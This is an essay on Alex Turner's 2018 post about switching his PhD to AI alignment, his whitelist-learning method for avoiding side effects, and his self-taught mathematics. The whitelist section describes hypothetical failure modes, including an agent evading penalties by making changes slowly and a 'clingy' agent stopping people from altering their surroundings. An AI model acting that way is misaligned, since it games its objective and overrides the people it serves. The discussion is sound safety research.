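# "Swimming Upstream": Alex Turner's 2018 essay on moving into AI alignment research

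## The essay and the events it recounts

Alex Turner, a doctoral student who writes online as TurnTrout, posted the essay *Swimming Upstream* on 3 June 2018 to LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. Turner recounts how, in the second year of his PhD and with no background in AI alignment, he won a summer internship in the field and then changed advisor to keep working in it. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Turner calls the field "AI safety" throughout the essay, as people often did in 2018.

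The essay is subtitled "A Case Study in Instrumental Rationality". LessWrong's standard definition of instrumental rationality, in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, is "systematically achieving your values", while epistemic rationality is improving the accuracy of one's beliefs. Turner's essay also has the site's *Case Study* tag, which is for posts that look at an idea through a real example, in this case a decision about his own career.

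Turner mentions his own study of mathematics only in a footnote, where he explains that he keeps at it because he enjoys it. He documents that study more fully in the series that includes the essay. In *Becoming Stronger*, he presents the series as a journey through the research guide of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a reading list for people preparing for alignment research. *Swimming Upstream* is the eighth post in the series, and most of the seven before it are about textbooks.

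### Turner at the start of 2018

Turner began his PhD in the autumn of 2016. He doesn't name his university or advisor in the essay, and the only clue to his research at the time is the word "molecules". Turner was a graduate student at Oregon State University when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2021). He already lived in Oregon when he first commented on LessWrong, so he presumably began his PhD at Oregon State too.

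Turner came to the subject through the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, which are LessWrong's founding texts. By his own account he did not read regularly before he found them, and it took *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan-fiction novel, to draw him in. In his early comments on LessWrong, Turner wrote that he had read several pieces on the danger from advanced AI without feeling that he had to do anything about it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* changed that, mostly because it kept him thinking about the problem for so long.

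At the time, he still described himself as "not yet working on alignment". His university taught nothing related to it, and the two professors interested in AI whom he had asked both dismissed the work. He planned to go through MIRI's reading list in his free time.

In the essay, Turner singles out a belief behind the plan. By January he had finished the Sequences and was curious about getting involved, but "not soon, of course", because he had a story in his head in which he must "labor and study for long years before becoming worthy". He adds that he would never have endorsed this story if someone had put it to him, but the early comments suggest that he acted on it anyway. He had not written to anyone in the field because he imagined that Yudkowsky and others got many such letters and would take him for an "annoying person who didn't read the syllabus".

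### The internship application

One of the openings Turner found was a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI wanted applicants with a strong mathematical background, which Turner did not think he had. It also wanted a research proposal, but he had come to terms with the alignment problem only weeks earlier and had "yet to read a single result in AI safety".

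He did not expect to get in, but he applied because the attempt would show him where to put his effort, so even a rejection would not mean he had wasted his time. He opened *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on several open research problems, and saw that it was 29 pages long. He first thought this was ridiculous, then that it would be a good opportunity to "try for five minutes". The phrase alludes to a complaint in the Sequences that people seldom make a serious effort at a hard problem, even when everything may depend on it.

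Turner picked the problem he found most interesting and tried to work out what success on it would look like. He writes that once he could see that, the idea "followed trivially". The whole process took about twenty minutes.

He distrusted the result for that reason, since a newcomer who has an idea after twenty minutes should expect that somebody has already had it or that it is obviously flawed. Turner was afraid of growing attached to the idea before he had checked, so he assumed that it was inadequate even for short-term uses and tried to break it. He did not trust his own judgement there either, so he wrote code and ran experiments, and the results supported the idea. He remained suspicious, and says that this led him to further insights.

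### Whitelist learning

Turner had chosen the problem of side effects. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in the way. The designer could penalize breaking vases, but no designer can list everything a robot should leave alone.

In whitelist learning, Turner's proposal to CHAI, the designer instead lists a few changes that the agent may make, and the agent incurs a penalty for every other change. Turner explained the method at length in *Worrying about the Vase* on 16 June 2018, thirteen days after the essay. The agent divides what it observes into objects and assigns probabilities to what each object might be. When an action shifts those probabilities, the agent incurs a penalty proportional to how much probability has moved,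 unless that kind of shift is on the whitelist.

Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the object in front of it is a vase and 10% confident that it is a heap of shards. It drives the box through the object, and the two figures swap, so 80 percentage points move from "vase" to "shards". If "vase to shards" is not on the whitelist, the agent receives a penalty proportional to that 0.8, in addition to its reward for delivering the box. If it steers around the vase, no object changes identity and there is no penalty. The designer never has to mention vases. The "learning" refers to how the agent builds the whitelist from examples of acceptable changes that the supervisor shows it.

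Each change on the list is also one-way, so a designer can permit "shards to vase" without permitting the reverse. Turner counted this as an advantage over earlier proposals that measure only how far the world has moved from some reference state. Such measures penalize mending a vase as much as breaking one. Victoria Krakovna, a side-effects researcher whom Turner quotes, had pointed out that under them an agent rewarded for saving a vase might save it, collect the reward and then smash it to return the world to the state it would otherwise have been in. Turner also expected the method to fail tolerably, because if the designer left a harmless change off the list, the agent would miss an opportunity but do no damage.

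Turner sketched a more general version that doesn't need named classes such as "vase". The agent represents each object as a point in a space where similar objects lie close together, so a change is a move from one point to another. The penalty depends on how far a change is from the nearest permitted change. The distance between two changes is the distance between their starting points plus the distance between their end points.

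In the post, Turner tested the simpler version on 100 small grid worlds he generated, each at most five squares by five. He rewarded two agents for reaching a goal square quickly and gave neither an explicit penalty for breaking things. One was an ordinary Q-learning agent, which learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action; the other was the same agent with a whitelist. He also added noise to the agents' recognition of objects. The ordinary agent finished every level but broke more than 80 vases. With reasonable amounts of noise, the whitelist agent also finished every level and broke none, but as the noise grew it failed up to ten levels. This is decent evidence that the penalty does what Turner designed it to do, but weak evidence about anything larger, because objects in a grid world are already separated and labelled, and much of the difficulty in a real room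 would be in separating and labelling them.

Turner acknowledged gaps in the method. The whitelist agent would not be penalized for passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, since the drive remains a drive. It could avoid the penalty by making a change slowly, because the method treats small drifts in belief as noise. It might come to regard a floor as a collection of tiles, after which tearing up the floor would no longer count as a change. He was most troubled by a fault he named "clinginess". The agent has a reason to prevent changes no matter who causes them, so it may try to stop people from altering their own surroundings. In the extreme, it might put everything into some protected stasis before carrying out its task. He called the underlying question of responsibility "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures", including both his own and other people's.

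He nonetheless wrote that he was "fairly confident" the method contributed to safety in the short and medium term, though he doubted it would work for much more capable systems. One commenter objected to that confidence, arguing that the method might help with housecleaning robots, but that a large literature on keeping today's machines from breaking vases could give people a false sense of security about superintelligent ones. Turner answered that research is sometimes incremental, and that he had deliberately made the problem easier in order to see which difficulties remained.

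Another commenter asked what advantage the method had over an existing one that also used a whitelist and let the agent ask a human about a few changes outside it. The same reader doubted that whitelisting escaped the problem of the rescued and then broken vase. There was therefore some basis for both parts of Turner's first suspicion, that his idea was either taken or flawed. But CHAI was choosing an intern, and a proposal can be good evidence of an applicant's promise even if it doesn't solve the problem. Turner was a student who had not read any results in the field when he saw the posting, and he had since taken up one of its open problems, devised a workable first attempt and tested it.

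### The question about molecules

While the application was pending, Turner was still doing his old research. He had also attended a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques and is close to the LessWrong community. On a visit to Berkeley, he shared a car with Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, and told her how he was preparing for technical work on AI safety. She asked, "Why are you working on molecules, then?"

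Turner writes that the question changed the course of his career, though not that evening. He conceded that he might be staying put out of habit, and said he was unsure he could do anything about it. Then she went home, and he looked for a ride in the rain, in an unfamiliar neighbourhood with hardly any phone reception. In hindsight he recognised that he had been avoiding the problem. He took it up a week later, using two CFAR techniques for sorting out one's own motives, and concluded that he was not doing what he wanted to do and that this would continue for another four years unless he acted.

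Turner had good reasons to hesitate. He held a paid research position in his advisor's lab, and leaving meant giving up that income with no promise of funding after the summer. He did not know whether a second-year student could make such a move, or whether any professor at the university would take him on to do this kind of work. If nobody did, he might have to end his studies or take out loans to continue, which he estimated could reach tens of thousands of dollars. He also respected the people in his lab and did not want to abandon them.

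CHAI accepted Turner as an intern soon afterwards. That settled his summer, but the internship would last only a few months, and he still had to decide what to do about the years left in his doctorate. He was elated and then uneasy, because "it's very easy to be reckless in this kind of situation", he writes. Before acting, he sought advice from CFAR staff, his university's confidential services and alignment researchers in several countries.

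### The change of advisor

Turner had to face his advisor, who did not share his view that researchers should be preparing safety measures for more advanced AI systems. He expected little support for a change of subject. He later wrote that he is not a natural nonconformist and that conflict makes him nervous. He found the courage to look for another advisor because he would rather have been expelled than miss the internship.

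The essay skips Turner's conversation with his advisor. It describes his preparations and his doubts about contradicting an expert he owed his position to, then jumps ahead by "many harrowing days and nights" to the outcome. Turner reports the advisor's reaction only in the comments, where he says the advisor argued against both the decision and alignment research in general, but "overall didn't take it personally" and respected that the choice was Turner's.

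That is much milder than the "significant institutional pressure" in the essay's opening lines. Both descriptions may be accurate, since an advisor can behave decently while funding rules and departmental habits still push a student to stay, and Turner did not know beforehand how the conversation would go. But his account of these events is the only one, and nothing in it suggests that anyone tried to stop him. Another commenter, a mathematician about to start a summer internship at MIRI, had found the same conversation easier because the advisors in that case knew nothing about AI and so had no real opinion on whether its safety mattered.

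Turner found a new advisor, whom he does not name in the essay. It was probably Prasad Tadepalli, who was supervising him by the time of the AXRP interview and co-authored the first paper discussed there. Turner planned to spend the summer of 2018 working under this advisor and the paper's other co-author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was then a doctoral researcher at Berkeley. He was to extend whitelist learning and inverse reward design, a method Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had published the year before. In inverse reward design, an agent treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, without taking it literally. Turner added in a footnote that "Objectives are subject to change", and by September he was writing about a different way to measure an agent's impact.

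## Turner's methods for deciding whether to change field

Turner began gathering evidence before he had decided whether to change field. In *Swimming Upstream* he calls the CHAI application a "valuable information-gathering move". Applying first made sense because an application takes a few evenings, while changing field can mean giving up a salary and perhaps a degree.

Decision theorists define the value of a piece of information as the difference between the outcome a person can expect when deciding with it and when deciding without it. For example, a hypothetical student might value staying in the old field at 0, and switching at +10 if it goes well (probability 0.4) or −8 if it goes badly (probability 0.6). The expected value of switching is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8, so without more information the student stays and gets 0.

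Now suppose the student could know in advance, with certainty, how the switch would go. With probability 0.4 it would go well, so the student switches and gains 10. Otherwise the student stays and gets 0. The expected value is now 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the information is worth up to 4.

No internship application is that informative. Suppose instead that its outcome correctly predicts how the switch would go 80% of the time, both when it would go well and when it would go badly. A student who switches only if accepted can expect 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 8 = 2.24, which is still well worth a few evenings. If the outcome were right only half the time, the application would be worth nothing, because an acceptance wouldn't change the odds and the student should stay anyway.

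Turner applied the same idea to his own feelings. When he caught himself avoiding the question of whether he wanted to continue his research, he told himself that looking was "a dominant strategy, since the value of information is never negative". This is a little loose, because a dominant strategy does at least as well as the alternatives however things turn out, and information can mislead in a particular case. The student with the 80% signal will sometimes get an acceptance, switch and lose 8. For an ideal reasoner, free information never lowers the *expected* result, because such a reasoner weighs it correctly and can always choose as before.

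People aren't ideal reasoners, and Turner withdraws the claim in his third footnote, saying he has "since updated away from this being true for humans in practice". He left the original sentence in place because he thought it would be dishonest to edit his reasoning afterwards. He doesn't explain why he changed his mind, but the rule can fail when someone overreacts to free information. Suppose that an acceptance arrives half the time regardless of whether the switch would go well, and that the student is so elated by it that he switches. His expected result is 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.4, which is worse than if he had never applied. Turner's unease when CHAI accepted him suggests that he saw a similar danger in his own case.

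### Working out what he wanted

Turner used the Litany of Tarski, a formula from the Sequences that is named after the logician Alfred Tarski, to make himself examine his feelings. The person reciting it resolves to believe something if it is true and to disbelieve it if it is false. The litany provides no evidence either way, but is meant to weaken the wish for one answer. Turner wanted it for permission: there was "nothing wrong with considering how I actually feel".

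He then turned to two techniques from CFAR. One was goal factoring, in which a person lists the goals that an activity serves and looks for a better way to meet each of them. Turner doesn't reproduce his list, but his worries suggest what it included. His place in the lab gave him an income and a route to a doctorate, and he worked there with people he respected. None of those goals required him to study molecules. A new advisor with funding could in principle provide the first two, and he could stay on good terms with his old colleagues after leaving. Elsewhere in the essay he describes something much like this method, crediting the CFAR workshop with teaching him to work out what he wants from the major parts of his life and to get it "with minimal downside".

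Internal double crux is a technique for resolving a conflict between two of one's own motives. The person argues for each motive in turn and looks for the beliefs the conflict depends on, without deciding beforehand which side should win. Turner used it at least twice. He first applied it to whether to change field, a week after Anna Salamon's question about molecules. He later applied it to his fears about what could happen, how much of his identity depended on the degree, and the kind of person he wanted to become. Turner's series, published under the name TurnTrout, also includes a post on the technique, *Internalizing Internal Double Crux*.

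These methods are good for finding out what a person wants, and after using them, Turner was sure that his field was wrong for him. He needed outside information to judge whether alignment research is important and whether a second-year student can get funding to do it, because the methods are much less useful for those questions.

### Looking for reasons against the switch

Turner asked himself what obvious moves would improve the decision, and what he would later wish he had done. A commenter recognised the advice of Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, to train yourself to do all the obvious preparation before a big decision. Turner replied that he had read it, absorbed it and forgotten to cite it. One of his obvious moves was to reread the chapter summaries of *Decisive*, a book about making choices that he had read earlier that year in case he faced a decision like this.

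Turner also did a pre-mortem, which means imagining that a plan has failed and asking why. He imagined that a year had passed since the switch and that it had been "a terrible move". He dealt with "the few reasons which surfaced", though he doesn't list them. The exercise takes little effort and is probably worth doing before any large decision. But people doing it alone can find only the failures they can imagine, and a newcomer to a field can't imagine very many. Turner's finding only a few reasons is therefore weak evidence that there were only a few.

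Turner partly guarded against being wrong by seeking out intelligent people who disagreed with him and checking whether they knew something he didn't, a habit he had kept since starting the Sequences. He would ask what it would feel like to be himself in a world where he was "totally wrong". He gives the example of Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who had attended a 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. When Turner saw a remark by Weld that he disagreed with, he went straight to the interview.

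Weld's case is mostly about priorities. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he says he worries much more about job loss than about machines turning on people. He is also more afraid of a terrorist programming an AI system to kill than of a system deciding to kill by itself. He thinks talk of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, distracts from problems likely to arrive sooner. He had made a similar argument a year earlier in a column for the technology news site GeekWire. His department quoted the column's claim that "computers have no hidden goals or secret motivations" (UW CSE, 2016).

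Weld disputes the urgency of Turner's project but accepts much of the rest. He points out that the automated trading system of the firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in forty-five minutes, though it was much less intelligent than AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. He concludes that powerful autonomous systems need constraints on their behaviour however intelligent they are, and that specifying those constraints is "extremely hard". Turner had designed whitelist learning for a very similar problem. Weld also applauds support for research on the problems of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of tasks. A critic who thought the research worthless would have been a harder test of Turner's plans. Turner doesn't record what he concluded from the interview.

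He also asked for advice systematically. He listed the people who might have experience of such a situation, assumed the list was incomplete, and asked who could help him extend it. He contacted CFAR's staff, his university's confidential services and an online group for CFAR workshop alumni. He received replies from researchers at universities, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In his fourth footnote, he thanks everyone who advised him and invites readers in the same position to contact him.

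Most people in this circle already thought AI safety was important, so on whether to switch fields, the advice of several sympathetic people was weaker evidence than their number suggests. The circle also probably included few people who had tried the field and given up, since they have less reason to stay in touch with it. It was a good source of advice on how to switch without ruining his position, which Turner also needed, because its members included people who had made such a move. He encountered dissent too, since his advisor disagreed with him and two other professors had already dismissed the subject.

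### Overruling an advisor

Turner still had to act against the judgement of his advisor, a senior scientist. He defends doing so in a passage headed "Gears Integrity". The heading refers to a gears-level model, an understanding detailed enough to show how each part of a thing affects the others. Turner argues that a detailed model takes precedence over an expert's opinion if it has withstood the expert's objections. He had a detailed model of why AI safety matters, so if he listened carefully to his advisor's objections and the model withstood them, he should have no qualms about acting on it.

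To explain why the advisor's standing shouldn't then decide the matter, Turner cites the slogan "argument screens off authority" from the Sequences. Yudkowsky (2007), in the post of that name, illustrates it with a slippery pavement. A sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and when it is running the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery. Somebody who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Once they know that the sprinkler is running, they should put it at 90%, and knowing that it is night adds nothing, because night matters only for what it implies about the sprinkler.

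Yudkowsky thinks expert opinion works in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because of those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist. A listener who has the arguments in hand has little more to learn from the belief:

P(claim | argument, authority) ≈ P(claim | argument)

Once the argument for a claim is known, the standing of the person making it barely changes the probability that the claim is true. In Yudkowsky's simplified diagram it does not change it at all, but he adds that in practice nobody can eliminate reliance on authority completely.

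The formula applies only if the listener knows the whole argument, including everything the expert took into account, and can follow it. To a listener who can't follow it, a technical argument is just "impressive noises". Yudkowsky still gives authority some weight when both conditions are met, because a better expert is more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and because judging a step in an argument can take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, although he found an error in one of Jaynes's books.

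It is doubtful that Turner met the conditions. He doesn't repeat his advisor's arguments against the switch and against alignment research, so nobody else can check how well his model held up against them. An advisor is also unlikely to give all the reasons for a professional judgement in a meeting. Turner himself decided whether his model had passed, and only months earlier he had not read a single result in the field. Most students who were wrong would presumably also say that their models had passed.

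The best reply is that deferring to experts would still have required Turner to judge which ones to trust, since his advisor disagreed with the researchers at CHAI and MIRI. He also took precautions against his own bias, including preparing himself to lose the argument. It is also unclear how much authority an expert in a neighbouring subject has on this question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. Of these, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts.

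That supports Turner's case somewhat but does not settle it, because people who find a subject unconvincing tend not to learn its vocabulary. Their unfamiliarity may be a result of their doubts. Field also found that safety researchers knew less than their colleagues about some standard ideas in machine learning, so a student cannot assume that only the other side has gaps.

The argument has another gap, because Turner's model only covered why AI safety matters. His advisor also had views about the specific decision, and a professor may know a good deal about it that a student doesn't, including how departments treat students who lose their funding. Turner's model therefore screens off the advisor's authority on AI risk, but not on the risks of changing advisor in the second year of a PhD.

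Turner concedes that the outside view, which judges a case by how similar cases usually turn out, is "clearly" that most graduate students who disagree with an advisor in this way are mistaken and come to regret it. But he answers with the slogan about argument and authority and a list of rights, including the right to disagree with honest, hardworking experts who all agree. Nobody had denied him those rights, and a right to disagree has no bearing on how often the people who exercise it are correct.

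One commenter instead questioned the concession itself, asking "Is it really?" and pointing out that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the future depends on some graduate student who is "deeply suspicious" of everything Hinton says. Hinton's view is compatible with what Turner conceded. If one suspicious student in a thousand overturns a field, the field gains from having all thousand, but the other 999 may still have reason for regret. The commenter's question is better than the example, because "clearly" is a strong word for a guess and Turner offers no figures for how often such students regret their choice.

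A better answer to the outside view would be to compare Turner with a narrower group. He disagreed with his advisor, but CHAI, a research group in the new field, had also just accepted him on the strength of a proposal. Students like that probably do better than most students who disagree with their advisors. Narrowing the group is fair as long as it stops before only the flattering cases remain. This comparison also makes CHAI's decision more important than the argument about authority, since the acceptance was the only evidence of Turner's promise that didn't depend on his own judgement.

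### Support for AI safety among researchers

In his fifth footnote, Turner tries to reassure readers who face the same disagreement. He writes that support for safety research "may soon become the majority position (if it is not already)" among AI professionals, and that anyone concerned is "not on the fringe". He notes that 1,273 AI researchers had signed the Future of Life Institute's AI principles. He cites a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which researchers on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

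Neither figure supports the forecast very well. Weld signed the principles too, but he told the Future of Life Institute that he had been "a little bit torn" because of the principles' wording and priorities. A signature shows agreement with the spirit of a document, and Weld's did not mean that he shared Turner's concern. The 2014 survey is about when human-level AI will arrive, and a person can expect it soon without wanting more research on its safety. Turner does repeat a warning that people who take the idea seriously may have been more likely to respond.

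The footnote's forecast was fairly accurate, though. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, the share of surveyed AI researchers who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly found that 68% of machine learning researchers wanted a higher priority for AI safety "broadly defined". When Turner wrote in 2018, the share had probably just passed half or was about to.

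Newer surveys mostly agree, though the results depend on the questions. In Field's survey, about 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, but even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned, about three quarters of the other respondents did too. Yet 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so some respondents evidently believed both that researchers should be concerned and that others are too concerned.

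AI researchers seldom name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry about AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analysed 4,260 survey responses from the summer of 2024 in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the written answers into categories. About 3% of answers concerned existential risk and 4% concerned alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

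This gives students less reason to take comfort in the footnote, though it doesn't refute Turner's forecast, because someone whose greatest worry is fraud can still want more alignment research. Most researchers would agree with a second-year student who tells an advisor that safety research deserves more attention, but few would put first the worry that might lead a student to give up a salary, that advanced AI may endanger everyone. Both surveys also had response rates of 10% or less, so neither reliably shows how researchers in general feel. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

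### Choosing an advisor

A student who has not yet chosen an advisor can avoid much of this conflict. About a year after the essay, Turner advised another prospective alignment researcher to choose a doctoral committee carefully. He had picked his own professors because they were easy to get along with and seemed open to longer-term concerns. He also recommended studying alignment in one's free time, making some proposals that show an ability to do original research, and only then looking for funding to do it full-time, which is close to the order he had followed himself.

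More recent advice for PhD students in AI safety is more about working well with a supervisor than leaving one. The advice is to develop a research agenda different from the supervisor's, while playing to the supervisor's strengths and framing ideas to suit their tastes. It is also considered reasonable to do work that excites other researchers in order to get their attention, provided that students don't deceive themselves about which work they consider important. This would have been some help to a student whose advisor would tolerate a side project. Turner expected no support for a change of subject, and he does not mention asking whether he could do alignment research part-time in his existing lab.

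## Teaching oneself mathematics for alignment research

In the first footnote to *Swimming Upstream*, Turner says his "secret" for learning so much mathematics is that he enjoys it. He had not known beforehand that he would, and he writes that "only the intensity of my desire to step up" got him to start.

Turner's enjoyment of mathematics was less new than the footnote suggests. As a child, he spent whole weekends on the next year's mathematics book, and at high school he was the outstanding mathematics student in his class. He drifted away from the subject at university, where he wanted to learn computer science and skimmed the underlying mathematics. A few weeks before the essay, he wrote that he had been silly to pretend for years that he didn't love mathematics. His case is therefore weak evidence about whether readers who have always disliked it would come to enjoy it.

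Turner still felt a sense of duty after he began to enjoy studying. When he reviewed his first textbook, he urged readers not to study out of a sense that they "should". But he also wrote that an intense desire to do something about humanity's precarious situation helped him get through every tedious assignment.

### The reading list

By the time of the essay, Turner had reviewed five textbooks in *Becoming Stronger*. They covered set theory, artificial intelligence, linear algebra, statistics and, in Terence Tao's *Analysis I*, real analysis (the theory behind calculus). He next reviewed a textbook on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, and then *Analysis II*. Books on logic, topology, differential equations and functional analysis came later. The series now has 22 posts, the latest about a manga guide to physiology, and has long since expanded beyond MIRI's research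 guide.

In *A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, Soares tells students what to learn if they want to become MIRI researchers. He lists set theory, computability and logic, probability, statistics, machine learning and AI as the basics, and recommends only some chapters of several of the books. After that, he advises studying one research topic in depth. He tells readers to skip what they already know and drop books they dislike. "Please do not grind away for the sake of grinding away," he writes, because the guide should be a tool for finding out where one can contribute and "not an obstacle to that goal".

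Turner was much stricter with himself. He also added linear algebra and real analysis to the list because he thought they belonged among Soares's basics, which have no heading for either.

### How Turner studied

Turner read the set theory book in just over a week while taking a heavy course load. The hardest part was Zorn's lemma. It states that, in a collection where some members rank above others, if every chain of ranked members has an upper bound in the collection, then the collection has a member that nothing outranks. He understood the statement but stared at the proof for three hours before class. On the bus home he resolved to understand it, and did. He then wrote his own outline of the proof because he thought the book's version was bad.

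For linear algebra he used Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*, which has 561 exercises. He set out to do nearly all of them, though in the last three chapters he did only a random 15% because he was learning little from doing more. If he was still stuck after ten to twenty minutes, he looked for a small hint and then asked himself what he should have noticed. The book took him four weeks, one of which he spent at the CFAR workshop. He guessed that an ordinary reading would have taken less than half the time.

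Turner did every exercise in *Analysis I* without looking up a solution. If he was still stuck after half an hour, he left the problem and came back to it. He often left his phone at home and took the book to an empty classroom, which he suspected had more than doubled what he learned in an hour. About three months after finding proofs "inordinately difficult", he picked out a favourite of his own, a proof that a smooth curve is flat at its peaks and troughs.

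Suppose that a function f has a derivative at x₀ and a local maximum there. Just to the left of x₀, f(x) − f(x₀) is zero or negative and x − x₀ is negative, so the ratio

(f(x) − f(x₀)) / (x − x₀)

is zero or positive. Just to the right, x − x₀ is positive, so the ratio is zero or negative. The derivative is the limit of this ratio from both sides, so it can only be zero.

Turner reached the same result by contradiction, using sequences of points. He mistakenly treats the local maximum as the largest value on the whole interval, when it only has to be the largest nearby. Shrinking the interval is enough to fix the proof, but a teacher would probably have pointed out the mistake.

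Another error in the same review lasted more than six years. Turner wrote that the derivative of an inverse function at x is 1/f′(x), and in November 2024 a reader told him that it is 1/f′(f⁻¹(x)). For example, if f(x) = x² for positive x, the inverse is the square root, which has a slope of 1/4 at x = 4, but Turner's formula gives 1/8.

Turner had foreseen this sort of problem. He had no degree in mathematics, and he worried that without teachers he would hold himself to too low a standard and not find out until he went to a workshop run by MIRIx, a network of independent local groups that work on MIRI's research problems. Publishing his work and asking questions online gave him some of the correction that teachers would have provided. In his review of Tao's second volume, *Turning Up the Heat* (2018), he warned readers off one exercise, calling it "wrong". The exercise asked for a strict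 contraction with a slope of 1 somewhere. Turner's edition defined a strict contraction as a function that shrinks every distance by at least some fixed factor, which rules out a slope of 1. A commenter proposed x/(1 + x) on the interval from 0 to 1, which brings every pair of points closer together but has a slope of 1 at zero. This function doesn't meet the definition in Turner's edition, but the commenter then found that a published correction had loosened the definition, which made the exercise solvable.

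### What he retained

Turner read roughly one textbook a month in early 2018. Later that year he injured his wrists typing up his ideas about measuring an agent's impact, and they took two years to heal fully. He became somewhat depressed and read less. For a long time he blamed the injury for his losing interest in textbooks, but he eventually decided the main cause was forgetting roughly 95% of what he read.

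In early 2020 an interviewer asked Turner to solve an integral that required only high-school calculus. Turner had reviewed calculus the previous spring but couldn't solve the integral, and he failed the interview. He then went back to studying algebraic topology.

His remedy was Anki, a flashcard program that shows each card again at spaced intervals. After 71 days he had about 900 cards on mathematics and other subjects. He also stopped finishing every book, and advised others to learn the most useful fifth of the concepts and exercises and then move on. He admitted that he had finished books partly because it would look impressive on a résumé. He now read several subjects at once and started with easy books, even when hard ones made him feel more sophisticated.

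Turner did keep some of what he learned in the earlier period. He could still write proofs and read notation quickly, and he stayed fluent in real analysis because he regularly used it in his research. His experience favours learning mathematics alongside work that needs it, although one person's memory is weak evidence for a general rule.

### The effort to catch up

In *Turning Up the Heat*, Turner considered the objection that he should learn mathematics as his alignment research required it. He replied that "concept-shaped holes are impossible to notice". For example, someone who had never studied information theory would not notice when it offered a helpful way to see a problem. He added that mathematical training makes thinking more rigorous.

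This is a fair argument for studying widely, but it gives no reason to stop, because it justifies the next textbook as well as the last. Turner later argued nearly the opposite in his advice on self-teaching, where he wrote that crucial concepts turn up everywhere, so a reader who has missed one will find out. The two claims are compatible if the first is about whole fields and the second is about concepts within a field the reader is already studying. Together they suggest learning a little of many subjects, but in 2018 Turner was doing every exercise in a few.

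The same review shows that his sense of duty had come to weigh on him more. He wrote that he had made "immense progress" but that it might not be enough. He judged himself by whether he could solve serious problems that might otherwise not be solved in time, and he did not think he could.

When he finished his doctorate in 2022, Turner published a list of his mistakes. The first was trying to "catch up" with other thinkers. He had wanted to be more like Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, who knew many facts and laws from many fields. He studied analysis, geometry and topology partly out of interest and partly because he felt he "owed a debt" until he knew as much as they did. He recognised the mistake by the summer of 2021, but thought he could have caught it in 2018 if he had been more honest with himself.

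A list of prerequisites gave Turner a clear next step, and without one he "would have felt adrift". Finishing a chapter is clear progress, but a person trying to work out what would make advanced AI safe can spend a month without knowing whether they have made any. In 2019 the researcher Daniel Filan suggested that Turner assemble a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner was uncomfortable and told himself that it made more sense to read more papers first. He later called this a rationalization, since nobody ever feels ready to assemble such a picture.

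Other people find a fixed order comforting too. In the discussion of *In set theory everything is a set*, another self-taught student says they began with set theory because Soares and Turner had, and because "I just wanted somewhere to start". That is a good reason to choose a first book, but a poor reason to still be following someone else's order many books later.

Yet in the same retrospective, Turner counts learning a lot of mathematics among his successes. The two verdicts are compatible because his mistake was his reason for studying, which also affected how much he studied and what he put off. A person can gain a great deal from learning analysis and still be wrong to think they must catch up with others before attempting the main problem, since somebody will always know more.

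Turner could have drawn part of this lesson from his own essay. He had made his proposal to CHAI before most of this study, and the basic version of whitelist learning needs little more than subtracting one probability from another. He had also rejected the idea that he must study for years first, yet his later effort to catch up seems to rest on the same idea. But the proposal doesn't show that the mathematics was unnecessary, because Turner later used real analysis to prove theorems about AI systems.

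### Advice to newcomers since the essay

In March 2019, nine months after Turner's essay, MIRI stopped recommending its own guide as the place to start. It told software engineers that they could apply for jobs there without knowing its research, and noted that the guide had changed little since 2015. It also passed on advice from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the abstract theory of agents, who had found the introductory class in every branch of mathematics helpful and later classes much less so. By 2022 MIRI was sending newcomers to other introductions instead.

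The most specific recent advice is for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside AI models. As of September 2025, newcomers were advised to spend at most a month on the basics, writing code from the start instead of reading papers for months, and then to learn by doing research. They were to begin with two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days, and to spend at least an hour after each one working out what went wrong. They could fill gaps in their knowledge as these came up during a project.

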